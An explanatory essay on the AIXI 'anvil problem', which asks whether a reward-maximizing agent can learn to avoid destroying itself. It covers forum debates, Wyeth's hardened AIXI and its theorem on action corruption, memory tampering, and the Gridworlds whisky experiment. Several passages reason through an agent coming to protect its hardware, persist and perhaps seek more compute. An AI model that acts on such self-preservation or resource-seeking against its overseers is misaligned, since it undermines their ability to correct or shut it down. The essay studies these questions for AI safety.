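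itaibn0 replied that this would be enough. If losing machines did not make the agent's goals harder to achieve, even an agent with a correct understanding of itself would have no reason to protect them. And an ally that always told the truth and carried out every request would deserve the same care as a part of oneself. This seems right for an agent that cares only about reward. Suppose it has six machines, each of which brings in 0.1 a step. As it loses them one by one, its reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then 0.4, and so on down to 0.1. It doesn't need a concept of death to guess the next number.

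Xia uses a series like this elsewhere in the dialogue. She says that AIXI, given 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, should put a high probability on 2 followed by endless zeros. Bensinger agrees but replies that the history of an agent standing at a cliff will look nothing like that series. He compares the agent to somebody who keeps getting burned and cut while trying to make toast, and asks what probability that person should give to the next attempt ending the universe. This reply works against an agent with one body and a jumble of memories, but less well against itaibn0's agent, whose engineers can produce the orderly series on purpose.

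itaibn0 deliberately left damage to the cables between the machines out of the example. Such damage would split the agent into several agents with different histories, and he did not know whether those would learn to behave sensibly.

### A computer that gives the same answers

Another commenter, dankane, imagined AIXI finding a large computer, which he called BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's. AIXI might suspect that BRAIN really moves the robot's arms. It could test this by making a trivial change to BRAIN that alters one unimportant output, and watching what the arms do. It would not drop an anvil on BRAIN instead, because if the suspicion were true, the loss would be very large.

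An agent that wants to know what BRAIN does has a reason to begin with a gentle experiment. Suppose AIXI thinks there is a one per cent chance that it can achieve nothing without BRAIN, and otherwise expects to be rewarded as before. Smashing BRAIN would lower its expected future reward by one per cent of 50, or 0.5, which is a whole step's reward. Changing one unimportant output would answer the same question with almost no loss of reward.

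Bensinger called this a reasonable scenario but said that AIXI would always see BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. People take more care when they experiment on something they believe to be themselves. dankane answered that AIXI would still expect its actions to stop affecting its percepts once BRAIN was gone, which is reason enough for care. A diver who doesn't believe her air hose is part of her still looks after it, because she knows it is her only supply of air. AIXI would have to learn that it depends on BRAIN in the same way.

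*AIXI and Existential Despair* describes how such a discovery might go wrong. An agent in a box, connected to the world by an input wire and an output wire, works out the physics of everything, including its own computer. Two models then predict its percepts equally well. In one, the agent's choices determine the signal on the output wire. In the other, the computer produces the signal by ordinary physics and the agent's choices have no effect. The second model might be about 10,000 bits shorter, since it doesn't have to specify how the choices control the wire. An agent that accepted it would see no difference between actions, so its behavior would depend on far-fetched hypotheses, such as one in which a particular string of digits brings a huge reward.

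Wyeth objected in a comment that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input, so they need no extra complexity to explain them. He added that a model in which no action matters should cancel out of the decision, because smashing BRAIN and protecting it are worth the same under that model. The choice then depends on the models in which actions do matter. After dankane's test, a good candidate is a model in which choices reach the arm through BRAIN unless somebody has tampered with it. An agent that gives this model enough weight will protect BRAIN.

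### From some damage to all of it

The agent's processor keeps running through all these lessons, so AIXI could still expect to do better once its body is gone, as in Bensinger's example of the clumsy body.

The weights show how strong that expectation would have to be. Suppose AIXI considers three possible results of total destruction. Its reward might fall to 0 for ever, which is worth 0. It might carry on at 0.5 a step, worth 50, or rise to 1, worth 100. Call the weights of the three $\ell$, $s$ and $f$, for loss, sameness and freedom. Staying intact is worth 50, so AIXI destroys itself only if

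$$50s + 100f > 50(\ell + s + f), \qquad \text{that is, if } f > \ell.$$

The possibility that destruction would change nothing does not affect AIXI's choice. AIXI can consider this outcome quite likely and still avoid the anvil, if it considers loss more likely than freedom.

Some kinds of damage can help the agent decide whether its body is generally in the way. If it is, removing parts of it should sometimes help. If that hypothesis gives each removal an even chance of opening up a new way to act, ten removals that open up nothing reduce its weight about a thousandfold relative to a hypothesis that predicted this result every time. Dead motors cannot be evidence against another version of the hypothesis, which says that only complete destruction frees the agent.

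| What AIXI observes | More damage, less control | The body is in the way | Only total damage frees the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motor dies and the arm hangs still | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| Taking off a dirty lens cover clears the view | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| With every sensor and motor unplugged, only blanks and zero reward arrive | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts, unless the processor must go too |

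Unplugging everything except the processor is the most informative of these experiments. The processor has to keep running so that AIXI receives a long series of blank percepts. If the engineers switch it off too, AIXI receives no percepts during the outage, and the first one afterward directly follows the last one before it. A night without power would then look to AIXI like a clock jumping from evening to morning, which might teach it that losing power is harmless.

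Even a perfect series of experiments with survivable injuries cannot refute one version of the hypothesis, in which freedom requires destroying the processor itself. AIXI would have to reject that version for being more complicated than its rivals, and whether it counts as more complicated depends on the prior.

Bensinger also points out that every blank AIXI has seen was followed by something else, just as its punishments always ended. This will be true of any robot in a well-run laboratory, where engineers repair whatever breaks. But AIXI can have reason to avoid a blank even if it expects the blank to end. If it expects 100 steps of zero reward and then a return to 0.5 a step, it values destruction at only about 18, against 50 for staying intact. The engineers could strengthen the lesson by leaving some parts permanently broken, and by letting AIXI see that blanks end only when somebody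 brings a spare part. AIXI could then infer that nobody would come to repair a robot at the bottom of a ravine.

### Damage that erases its own lesson

Damage to memory is harder to learn from. Bensinger notes that an agent can't learn much from tampering with its memory if the tampering makes it forget what it did. Suppose AIXI opens its memory unit at noon and loses all its memories since eleven. It is then as curious about the unit as it was at eleven, and may well open it again.

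Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied agents whose memories the environment can rewrite. They proved that an agent can sometimes detect the changes. It recalculates what it would have done at each step, given the recorded observations, and if a recorded action differs, the record is false. But they also proved that an environment can keep altering the agent's memory indefinitely without being detected this way. It might let the agent run for ten steps, delete the last five from memory, change the last remaining observation, and repeat the process. Every action left on record is one the agent would have chosen, so the check finds no mismatch.

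A reliable clock would reveal missing time. Orseau and Ring argue that even with such a clock, some environments could keep replacing a reward-seeking agent's memories forever, because its behaviour can become predictable and therefore easy to forge. A loose memory chip doesn't forge memories to fit the agent's behaviour, so after an ordinary accident AIXI would probably find the clock an hour ahead, a screwdriver in its hand and a half-finished job it doesn't remember starting. It could learn that opening the unit makes clocks jump and work go missing, as long as the evidence outside its memory survives and the loss is small enough for it to understand what it finds.

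### Fear of losing control

If the lessons succeed, AIXI will try to avoid losing its effect on the world, without necessarily understanding that it can die. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a simulated agent that behaves similarly. It lives in a world of blocks with a stream of lava running through it, and seeks only empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what it senses later. The agent usually fetched a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed to the other side. It avoided dying although death carried no penalty, because a dead agent's actions have no effect. But its calculations already treated death as the end of its influence, which AIXI would have to learn.

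*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes that injury and death differ in degree. An injury leaves an agent with fewer possible futures and makes some losses harder to reverse, and death is the extreme case of both. An agent that judged injuries by the options they remove would already have a measure that applies to death, which would make it easier to learn to avoid dying. This remains a proposal, and the paper outlines a framework for studying it.

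*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that treating death as just a loss of options works only in toy models. When a real agent dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and disorder increases. Death should therefore attract an agent that seeks variety for its own sake, unless the agent starts with a distinction between itself and the world. AIXI starts with that distinction and seeks reward, so this danger doesn't apply to it, and its Cartesian boundary may even be an advantage here.

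AIXI avoids losing control only to the extent that control brings it reward. If the robot would earn 0.45 a step by doing nothing and 0.5 by working, losing all control would reduce its total reward by only 5, and a modest chance of something better could outweigh that. The agent also has to learn to protect the right object. If one AIXI computer in a basement controls ten delivery drones, each lost drone reduces the agent's reward by a tenth, so it soon learns to look after drones. This teaches it nothing about protecting the computer, which it may see only as a machine using electricity that could charge another drone.

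AIXI would be reasonably safe if it knew that every order it gives passes through the computer. Engineers could show it this by interfering gently with the computer, so that AIXI sees a drone turn left after it chose right. How AIXI interprets the error depends on whether it remembers choosing left or right.

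## Harmless tampering: an agent that recalculates its past choices

When people put electrodes in a brain and see behaviour change, they can conclude that thinking is physical. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether the same experiment would teach AIXI this, then noticed that they had slightly different agents in mind. The two agents make identical choices until something inside the processor changes a choice and the memory stores the changed version.

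Wyeth explained the difference in *Free Will and Dodging Anvils*, a post on the forum LessWrong dated 29 August 2024. He calls it "action corruption" when something outside the agent's policy changes the action the agent would have taken. He proposes that engineers tamper with the processor briefly and harmlessly, so that the agent learns how physical interference affects its actions before it encounters an anvil.

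### A gap in the definition

AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward, counted from the first step. Like any policy, it also specifies what to do after off-policy histories, which contain actions the policy would not have chosen. But an agent that always does what it decides never encounters an off-policy history, so the policy's choices for those histories don't affect its expected reward.

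Suppose AIXI's best first action is to raise its right arm. Two policies could both start this way and act identically afterwards, but differ in what they would do after a history that begins with raising the left arm. Both earn the same reward, so the definition of AIXI doesn't determine which one it follows. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) calls such agents traditionally equivalent. An ordinary environment can't distinguish them because it responds only to what an agent actually does.

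This gap only becomes important when the agent has a body that can fail to carry out its choices, so for a long time it hardly mattered. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's 2000 paper, gives the best policy for a known environment both as a single function and as a step-by-step calculation, and shows that the two are equivalent. Wyeth and Hutter give a similar step-by-step rule in their paper on embeddedness, and add in a footnote that the optimal policy may ignore this rule off-policy.

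### The clumsy friend

The usual way to fill the gap is to have AIXI act as well as it can from wherever it finds itself. It takes the recorded actions as given, updates its weights on the percepts that followed, and picks the best next action. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. AIXI sees both the buttons and the screen, so it can learn a lot about the game from the friend's mistakes, but it learns nothing about why the friend pressed those buttons.

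If an electrode makes AIXI choose badly, AIXI will treat the bad choices like any other past actions. It doesn't require its hypotheses to predict actions, so none of them loses weight because a recorded action was foolish.

The other way is for AIXI to work out what it would have done. Wyeth first fixes a rule for breaking ties, so that AIXI's policy gives exactly one action for every history. The agent then goes back to the beginning. It calculates its first choice, adds the first percept it really received, calculates its second choice from those two, and continues up to the present. In symbols, with $a^*$ for the recalculated actions and $e$ for the percepts:

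$$a^*_t = \pi^{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1}), \qquad \pi^{\text{off}}(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}) = a^*_t.$$

The recorded actions $a$ appear on the left of the second equation but do not affect the result. The agent behaves as if it had no memory of its actions and could only reconstruct them. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening of electronics against radiation, and credits the invention to himself and Hutter. Recalculating the whole past multiplies the running time of an approximation by roughly the number of steps so far but, according to Wyeth, does not make AIXI any more uncomputable.

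Wyeth thinks people may resemble the hardened version. They see their hands move and hear themselves speak, but these are percepts. A memory of the decision itself would be much harder to describe, and he suspects that people reconstruct their decisions afterward. He admits this argument is far from rigorous, and nothing else in the proposal depends on it.

He also compares his agent to the "reality check" of Alexander and colleagues. Their modified agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If it finds a mismatch, it treats the history as unreal and repeats one fixed action from then on. This seemed to help some standard learning programs in test worlds that simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do in imaginary situations. But it would be a poor design for a robot with a damaged processor, because a single altered action would make the robot repeat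 the fixed action forever. Hardened AIXI instead replaces the altered action in its calculations and carries on.

### A magnet and two levers

A robot can pull a green lever for a reward of 1 or a red lever for no reward. Its camera shows which lever moves. After some training, the robot always pulls green. The engineers then hold a magnet against its processor, in view of the camera. While the magnet is there, it reverses every choice before the robot's memory stores it. When the robot chooses green, its memory stores red and its arm pulls the red lever.

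Under a plain hypothesis, the lever the robot chooses moves, with or without a magnet. Under a crossed hypothesis, the other lever moves whenever the magnet is in view. If the crossed hypothesis takes 10 more bits to describe, it starts with about a thousandth of the plain one's weight. If both allow for a slip once in a hundred pulls, each pull with the magnet in place changes the odds between them by a factor of 99.

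| Pulls with the magnet so far | Weight of "crossed" for ordinary AIXI | Weight of "crossed" for hardened AIXI | Hardened AIXI's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Green |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | Green |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 91% | Red |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | Red |

Ordinary AIXI's record shows that it chose red, red moved and no reward came, just as the plain hypothesis predicted. It therefore decides to pull green next time, and the magnet turns green into red again. As long as the magnet stays, AIXI earns nothing and grows more confident that the magnet is harmless.

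Hardened AIXI calculates that it chose green but sees that red moved. After two such surprises it concludes that the levers are probably crossed, so it chooses red, the magnet turns this into green, and the reward returns. (Switching earlier as an experiment would not help, since either choice tests the two hypotheses equally well.) When the engineers remove the magnet, the two hypotheses agree again and it goes back to choosing green.

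Whether the agents differ depends on where the magnet acts. If it disturbed only the wire between the processor and the arm, the memory would correctly store green, and ordinary AIXI would learn about the crossed levers as quickly as the hardened version. The anonymous specialist in Bensinger's discussion had this kind of damage in mind. The hardened version is useful when the damage is further in and makes the agent's own record of its choices wrong.

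Wyeth gives a more realistic example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Wyeth expects that ordinary AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Because it plans its future actions, it doesn't predict whether it will carry them out. Hardened AIXI could learn that its actions go wrong in those rooms and would go in only if the job was worth the risk.

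### Robots and whisky

Simple learning programs show a similar difference. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a small game in which an agent walks across a grid to a gold coin worth 50 points. If the agent drinks a flask of whisky on the way, most of its later moves become random, and it has trouble reaching the gold. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt trained four learning algorithms on a smaller version of the game, in which drinking also earned a small reward and the drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold.

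Two of the four algorithms learned to drink the whisky. One was Q-learning, which estimates how much reward follows from each move in each position. In this experiment it learned from the moves actually made. Langlois and Everitt proved that under these conditions it settles on the policy that would be best if nothing altered its moves. Like ordinary AIXI in the radioactive room, it values each position as though it will move sensibly from there. An algorithm that compared whole policies by their total reward learned to avoid the whisky.

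Langlois and Everitt add that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if it observed its original moves instead of the altered ones. Hardened AIXI gets this information by recalculating its past choices. For a game on a grid, storing the intended move would be easier. But a damaged processor may never produce the right choice, so there would be nothing to store, whereas an agent can still work out afterwards what the choice should have been.

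The whisky experiment is only partial evidence about whether an agent can learn not to drop an anvil on itself. The programs trained for 100 million steps and could get drunk repeatedly, because each new round started them sober.

### The theorem

Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI handles a corrupted body exactly as ordinary AIXI would handle a game with the corruption built into its rules.

Let $f$ be the corruption. It takes the action $a_t$ that the agent intends and gives the probability that some action $a'_t$ comes out instead. This probability may depend on earlier actions and percepts, so $f$ can leave the agent alone until a magnet appears. An agent with policy $\pi$ and a corrupted body then behaves according to the corrupted policy

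$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}e_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}a_t, e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid a'_{<t}e_{<t}).$$

The notation $a'_{<t}$ means all the altered actions before step $t$, which are the ones in the agent's record. The sum runs over every action the agent might have intended.

The corruption can also go on the other side of the boundary. If $\mu$ is the original environment, the extended environment $\mu_f$ accepts the intended actions, alters them according to $f$, and passes the results to $\mu$:

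$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i}).$$

In Wyeth's video-game analogy, a friend in another room has hacked the console and sometimes changes the player's moves. To the player, this is part of the game. AIXI has a hypothesis for $\mu_f$ whenever $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, as in the specialist's argument about garbled actions.

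According to the theorem, every sequence of percepts has the same probability in the two cases:

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi^{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}(a^*_{1:t}e_{1:t}).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that hardened AIXI, with a corrupted body in the original environment, receives the percepts $e_{1:t}$, regardless of which actions came out. The right-hand side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives them in the extended environment, where nothing interferes with its choices before it outputs them.

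The proof is short. Pick any sequence of percepts. Hardened AIXI calculates its intended actions from the percepts alone, so they must be $a^*$, no matter how the corruption altered earlier actions. The sum over intended actions in the corrupted policy therefore has only one term that isn't zero. The probability of these percepts together with one particular sequence of altered actions is

$$\mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a^*_i, e_{<i}).$$

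Summing this over all possible altered actions gives $\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a^*_{1:t})$, by the definition of $\mu_f$. Ordinary AIXI in the extended environment also takes the actions $a^*$ when it receives these percepts, so it receives them with the same probability. The argument would fail for ordinary AIXI with a corrupted body, because its later choices depend on which altered actions are in its record.

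Since rewards are part of the percepts, the two agents also have the same expected reward. In the lever game, the robot with a magnet on its processor does exactly as well as a healthy robot whose levers somebody has crossed. The proof works for any deterministic policy, not only AIXI's.

A corollary covers agents whose percepts each contain an image clear enough to identify the action that came out. Only one sequence of altered actions then fits any given sequence of percepts, so the sum on the left-hand side reduces to a single term. Hardened AIXI is then like a player who sees the friend's changes on the screen.

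Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable action corruption. "Optimally" has a limited meaning here. The theorem applies, for example, to a corruption that does nothing until an anvil lands and then keeps the arm still forever. It implies that hardened AIXI does exactly as well under this corruption as ordinary AIXI does in a game where dropping the anvil disables the controller. If ordinary AIXI would drop the anvil in that game, so would hardened AIXI. The new definition lets AIXI represent a danger that it couldn't before, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXI will predict it.

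### From the magnet to the anvil

Wyeth relies on an informal argument, which assumes that somebody has built a very good approximation of AIXI. As precautions before giving it powerful motors, they have let it study the outside world, and they have tampered with its processor without doing lasting harm.

Hardened AIXI behaves differently from ordinary AIXI only if something tampers with the robot, because otherwise its recalculated actions always match its recorded ones. The tampering must also be reversible, because a real magnet could disturb the recalculation too. In the theorem, the recalculation is always correct and $f$ acts on the result. Once the magnet is gone, the robot can recalculate the episode with a working processor and find the mismatches. It still needs an accurate record of its percepts, and the theorem gives no protection against forged memories of the kind Orseau and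 Ring studied.

The robot should also be able to see its own actions. If it received only its reward, it might conclude that the magnet had changed which lever gives the reward. It would still choose red and do just as well in the lever game, but without learning anything about its processor. Seeing its arm pull the wrong lever lets the robot rule out that explanation.

Under these conditions, AIXI will learn to predict the magnet's effects well. It has convergence guarantees, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as on-policy results, for percepts that follow the actions it actually takes. By the theorem, hardened AIXI learns about its corrupted body as ordinary AIXI would learn about the extended environment, so the same guarantees apply. These guarantees don't cover percepts that would follow an action it has never taken, such as dropping an anvil.

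The step from magnets to anvils therefore depends on simplicity. Wyeth expects the agent to give more weight to environments $\mu_f$ in which the corruption follows from the physics of its processor. An agent that already knows how magnets affect circuits needs few extra bits to describe their effect on its own circuit, and the same physics implies that a crushed circuit will not recover. In a footnote, he assumes more broadly that any theory people can easily describe has a reasonable weight in the universal prior, and that AIXI will eventually adopt it if it is useful for prediction.

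This is plausible, but it depends on what the engineers do. In the example, the hypothesis "the magnet crosses the levers" took 10 bits. If a general law about the processor takes 150 bits, a thousand repetitions with the same magnet won't make the law any more likely relative to that hypothesis, because both predict them equally well. The engineers would do better to vary the tampering by warming the processor, lowering its voltage or loosening a board. If each new effect adds 10 bits to a list of specific effects, the law, which is the only one of the two that also applies to anvils, is the shorter description from the sixteenth effect on.

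In the lever game, the decision is easy once the robot gives the law some weight. The robot already earns the maximum reward of 1 per step, worth 100 in total with a one per cent discount, so dropping the anvil can't improve its reward. If it assigns any probability to the drop leaving its arm motionless and its reward at zero, dropping the anvil is worse than leaving it alone. A robot that earns less has more to gain, so it must think loss more likely before it decides against the drop. It might suppose that a disturbed processor spoils its actions and that removing the processor would end the interference. The physics of wires is evidence against this, because a motor with nothing connected to it doesn't turn.

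Wyeth writes on his profile page, *Cole Wyeth*, that he tries to make his papers reliable enough to stand by in ten years, but that discussion of his forum posts often changes his mind. The chance that he will change his mind matters for his argument about the anvil, but not for the theorem, because any reader can check the proof. Two weeks after the post, in *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, he wrote that his change "seems to solve the anvil problem in practice". Elsewhere in the same list, he wrote only that the change weakly suggests that simple variations of AIXI work when they are part of their environment. The encyclopedia entry *Anvil Problem* now mentions the argument that redefining AIXI's off-policy behaviour may fix the problem in practice.

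### Free will

The post's title refers to a possible side effect. A hardened AIXI that learns how its processor works could conclude, like the despairing agent in a box, that its choices make no difference.

Wyeth answers that physics predicts poorly what a working AIXI will do. Its choices result from an enormous calculation, and AIXI has no exact hypothesis for a machine that performs it. But the recalculated choice predicts the undisturbed arm perfectly. Suppose a physical model gives each of the robot's actual moves a probability of 0.9, while the hypothesis that the arm follows the recalculated choice gives each a probability of 1. The second hypothesis gains about 0.15 bits on the first at every step. Even if it began 10,000 bits behind, it would catch up after about 66,000 steps.

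While the magnet is in place, the physical model predicts better. Wyeth writes that hardened AIXI "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will", since it can combine the two models, relying on its choices when nothing interferes and on physics when something does.

The argument is weaker for a robot with a repetitive job. If it has pulled the green lever every day for a year, a model that ignores its choices and always predicts "green" has been right every time. But as Wyeth argued about the agent in the box, such a model doesn't affect the robot's choice, because it makes the same prediction for every action.

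### Better computers and untouched robots

A real robot could only approximate $a^*$, and its approximation would improve with more computing power. Suppose engineers install a faster processor, and the robot recalculates its last 200 moves and finds that it would now have made 30 of them differently. The mismatches arise because the old processor approximated $a^*$ less well, not because anyone tampered with the moves. But the robot sees only the mismatches, so it may treat its old mistakes as corruption.

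The agent might then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and try to get more. This would answer Bensinger's complaint that AIXI neglects useful hardware upgrades. Wyeth thinks this could happen with some methods of approximation, but he hasn't been able to prove it, because an approximation's answers may fluctuate before they settle. He agreed with a commenter that an agent may find it harder to understand an increase in its intelligence than a decrease, and he regards the question as open.

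Hardened AIXI also seems unable to do anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in the world. A physicist can argue that the early universe must have allowed life to develop, since she is here to study it. Hardened AIXI doesn't appear as an observer in any of the worlds it considers, so it can't start from the fact of its own existence. Wyeth isn't sure whether this matters in practice or is only a philosophical objection.

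Wyeth mentions another limit that is more relevant to the anvil problem. Hardened AIXI learns that it has a body only by noticing that physical events interfere with its performance, so seeing that computers exist may not be enough to make it consider that it is running on one. He isn't certain about this either, and he can't think of a case where it would be a defect in practice. A robot whose engineers skipped the tampering might be such a case. It could tour a factory, learn how processors work and read its own manual, but its recalculated choices would still match its recorded ones every time, so it might never consider that it runs on a processor.

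## Whether the standard prior gives death any weight

A robot that has never been punished, injured or tampered with has only its prior and its general knowledge of the world to go on when it picks up its first anvil. AIXI's hypothesis class includes programs in which the anvil ends everything. Their weight depends on their length relative to programs in which the robot carries on, and Bensinger and his commenters disagreed about how the lengths compare.

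### The price of an ending

In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia suggests adding halting programs to AIXI's hypothesis class, so that AIXI can consider the possibility that the machine supplying its experiences stops running. Bensinger answers that a halting program must contain an instruction to halt. The same program without that instruction is shorter, fits past observations equally well, and runs forever.

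Each bit of the instruction halves the halting program's weight, so with a ten-bit instruction it starts with $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1,024, of its twin's weight. Experience cannot change this ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until the anvil lands.

Xia also proposes adding a third symbol, 2, to AIXI's input of 0s and 1s, to mean death. Bensinger points out that the label isn't enough, since AIXI could predict a 2 and then more 0s and 1s. The designers could delete every program that prints anything else after a 2. The symbol would then behave like death, but AIXI would still consider it unlikely, because its prior gives longer programs less weight. A program that prints the robot's whole history and then endless 2s is longer than at least one program that prints the same history and then more 0s and 1s. Bensinger says that for AIXI, expecting a 2 would be like seeing the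 numbers 6, 4, 2 and predicting that the next item is "pineapple".

Ten bits may be an underestimate, because the program also has to specify when to halt. If it halts at step 5,000 whatever the robot does, the robot has no reason to treat the anvil differently from anything else. To affect the robot's choice, the program must make halting depend on whether the anvil drops, and a condition such as "when something heavy lands on the box in the robot's torso" could take hundreds of bits to specify from scratch.

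Still, a small weight on death can be enough to keep a robot from dropping the anvil. The robot that earns 0.5 a step expects 50 in total if it leaves the anvil alone. If it gives the halting program 1/1,025 of the weight and otherwise expects life to go on as before, dropping the anvil is worth about 49.95, so it leaves the anvil alone. As with the injured robot, the choice depends only on whether improvement has more weight than loss. But a program in which the reward jumps when the anvil lands also needs extra bits. Bensinger's halting argument shows that the prior gives death far less weight than business as usual. For the robot to drop the anvil, the prior must also give death less weight than improvement, which the argument does not show.

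### A world and a place to read from

Cyan, a Bayesian statistician who commented on the essay, thought Bensinger had the lengths the wrong way round. Cyan pointed out that AIXI's hypotheses can model an entire universe. Such a program consists of the world's physics and a rule that reads the percepts from one place in that world, such as the wires between the camera and the processor.

Suppose the physics takes 5,000 bits and the reading rule takes 200. The physics already covers what an anvil does to wires, just as it covers what happens to a vase the robot has never dropped. After the impact, the rule reads wires that carry no signal. To predict that the robot will still see the laboratory, the program needs an exception, such as "once the wires are flat, work out what an undamaged camera would have shown". If the exception takes 40 bits, the program that contains it has about a trillionth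 of the weight of the program without it, so Bensinger's arithmetic now counts against immortality.

Cyan expected programs that are wrong about physics in general to lose their weight as the robot learned how the world works. Programs that are wrong only about the robot's destruction would survive, but they would be longer because they would have to treat one chunk of the universe as special.

itaibn0, who had proposed the agent with a machine in every city, answered that every program with any weight already treats that chunk as special. It is the chunk that correlates with AIXI's inputs and actions, and AIXI considers the rest of the simulated universe only because of those correlations. Cyan replied that there are two kinds of special. The robot can learn that its percepts come from certain wires, and this is true. That the percepts would keep coming after an anvil had flattened the wires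 is a further claim, and it is false.

Cyan's reply seems right but incomplete. Every program of this type needs some rule for finding the percepts, so the 200 bits don't favour either side. But a program can single out a place in more than one way. "Read the voltage on these wires" gives a flat signal after the impact, while "read the light arriving at this point in the room" still gives a view of the room. Ordinary breakdowns can distinguish the two rules, since the second fails the first time somebody unplugs the camera.

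The reward also comes down a wire. If no voltage means a reward of 0, a robot that expects a flat signal has good reason to leave the anvil alone. If the engineers made no voltage mean a reward of 1, the robot would expect the highest reward from the same flat signal. Cyan's argument would let the robot correctly predict the signals on its wires, but whether that prediction deters it depends on how the engineers mapped voltage to reward.

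Bensinger conceded in these exchanges that AIXI's class includes experts who understand AIXI's hardware, but said they seemed unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability. He also wrote that if AIXI starts without a conception of death and later arrives at one, his criticism is "very wrong". His remaining reservation was that a halting program is more like a prediction that everything ends, AIXI included, than a description of a world that goes on without AIXI. The difference matters to builders who want an agent whose goals include what happens in the laboratory after it is gone. AIXI's only goal is its reward, so the difference does not affect its decision about the anvil.

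### What would decide the matter

Settling the dispute would require comparing two groups of programs that fit the robot's whole history: those that predict little or no further reward from the anvil, and those that predict more reward than the robot gets now. The shortest programs in each group carry most of that group's weight. No algorithm can find them in general, because the length of the shortest description is uncomputable. The answer may also depend on the programming language, since a 40-bit difference in one language could disappear or reverse in another.

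Which accounting is right also seems to depend on how much the robot has observed. After ten minutes in an empty room, the shortest program that fits its observations may contain no physics, only a rule for printing grey walls, and Bensinger's accounting seems right. After years of reading textbooks and watching things break, a program without physics would need enormous lists of special cases, and Cyan's accounting looks better. If so, the robot is in most danger early on, which fits Wyeth's advice that engineers should protect it until it has learned enough.

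Commenters also discussed experiments. Shmi asked whether anyone could build a small AIXI*tl* inside a simple universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. V_V compared this to designing a racing car by choosing the position of every atom. Houshalter suggested Core Wars, a contest between programs that share a computer's memory, and predicted that AIXI would kill itself fairly quickly. TimFreeman pointed out that toy models can be very small if the agent considers only a short, fixed list of hypotheses. But whoever writes the list also chooses their weights, so such an experiment could show how an agent acts on a given belief about death, not which belief the universal prior would produce.

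### Programs that fall silent

Both speakers in the dialogue assume that halting programs must be added to AIXI's class. Wyeth corrected this in a later comment on the essay, noting that some programs already in the class run forever without printing anything more. Wyeth wrote that the probability of output stopping this way eventually approaches zero, but that it could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

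The designers could not easily remove these programs either. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe a version of Solomonoff's prior that leaves them out, but no ordinary program can converge on this version, even with unlimited time to revise its answers.

A program can stop producing percepts without containing an instruction to stop, so the ending adds no bits to its length. Suppose the reading rule is "wait for the next signal from the camera, then copy it". While the camera works, the program produces the usual stream of percepts. After the anvil lands, no signal comes, and the program waits forever unless somebody repairs the robot.

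A robot that is off at night gets evidence for the waiting rule. A rule that reads the wires at every tick of a clock predicts hours of blank percepts during the night, but the robot only sees the clock jump to morning, as the waiting rule predicts. So the same nights that could make a power cut look harmless also favour programs in which a permanent loss of power means no more percepts. Nobody has shown that the shortest program for a real robot's history would be one of these, but the example shows that an ending need not add ten bits to a program.

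### Missing probability as death

If a program may fall silent, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts add up to less than one. Mathematicians call such a rule a semimeasure, and call it a proper measure if the probabilities always add up to exactly one. Martin and colleagues study the shortfall, known as the semimeasure loss. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the loss in an environment $\nu$ is

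$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha).$$

If a model assigns probability 0.5 to seeing the laboratory after the drop, 0.3 to seeing a black screen, and 0 to every other percept, the loss is 0.2.

Martin and colleagues interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies. A policy chooses each action in response to a history that ends in a percept. If the percept never comes, the policy has nothing to respond to, so the agent and environment stop interacting. Semimeasures can represent any pattern of risk, such as a one per cent chance of death at this step and certain death at the next.

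Death can also be modelled as a state the agent can't leave, where it gets the same percept whatever it does. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models are equivalent for a reward-maximizing agent if the reward in the death state is 0. For any environment $\mu$, they construct an environment $\mu'$ with one extra percept, which stands for death and carries a reward of 0. The ordinary percepts keep their probabilities, and the death percept gets whatever probability $\mu$ leaves unassigned. Once the death percept appears, it repeats forever.

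The value of a policy $\pi$ from step $t$ onwards is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h) = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\gamma_k}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{s} \mu^{\pi}(s \mid h)\, r_k,$$

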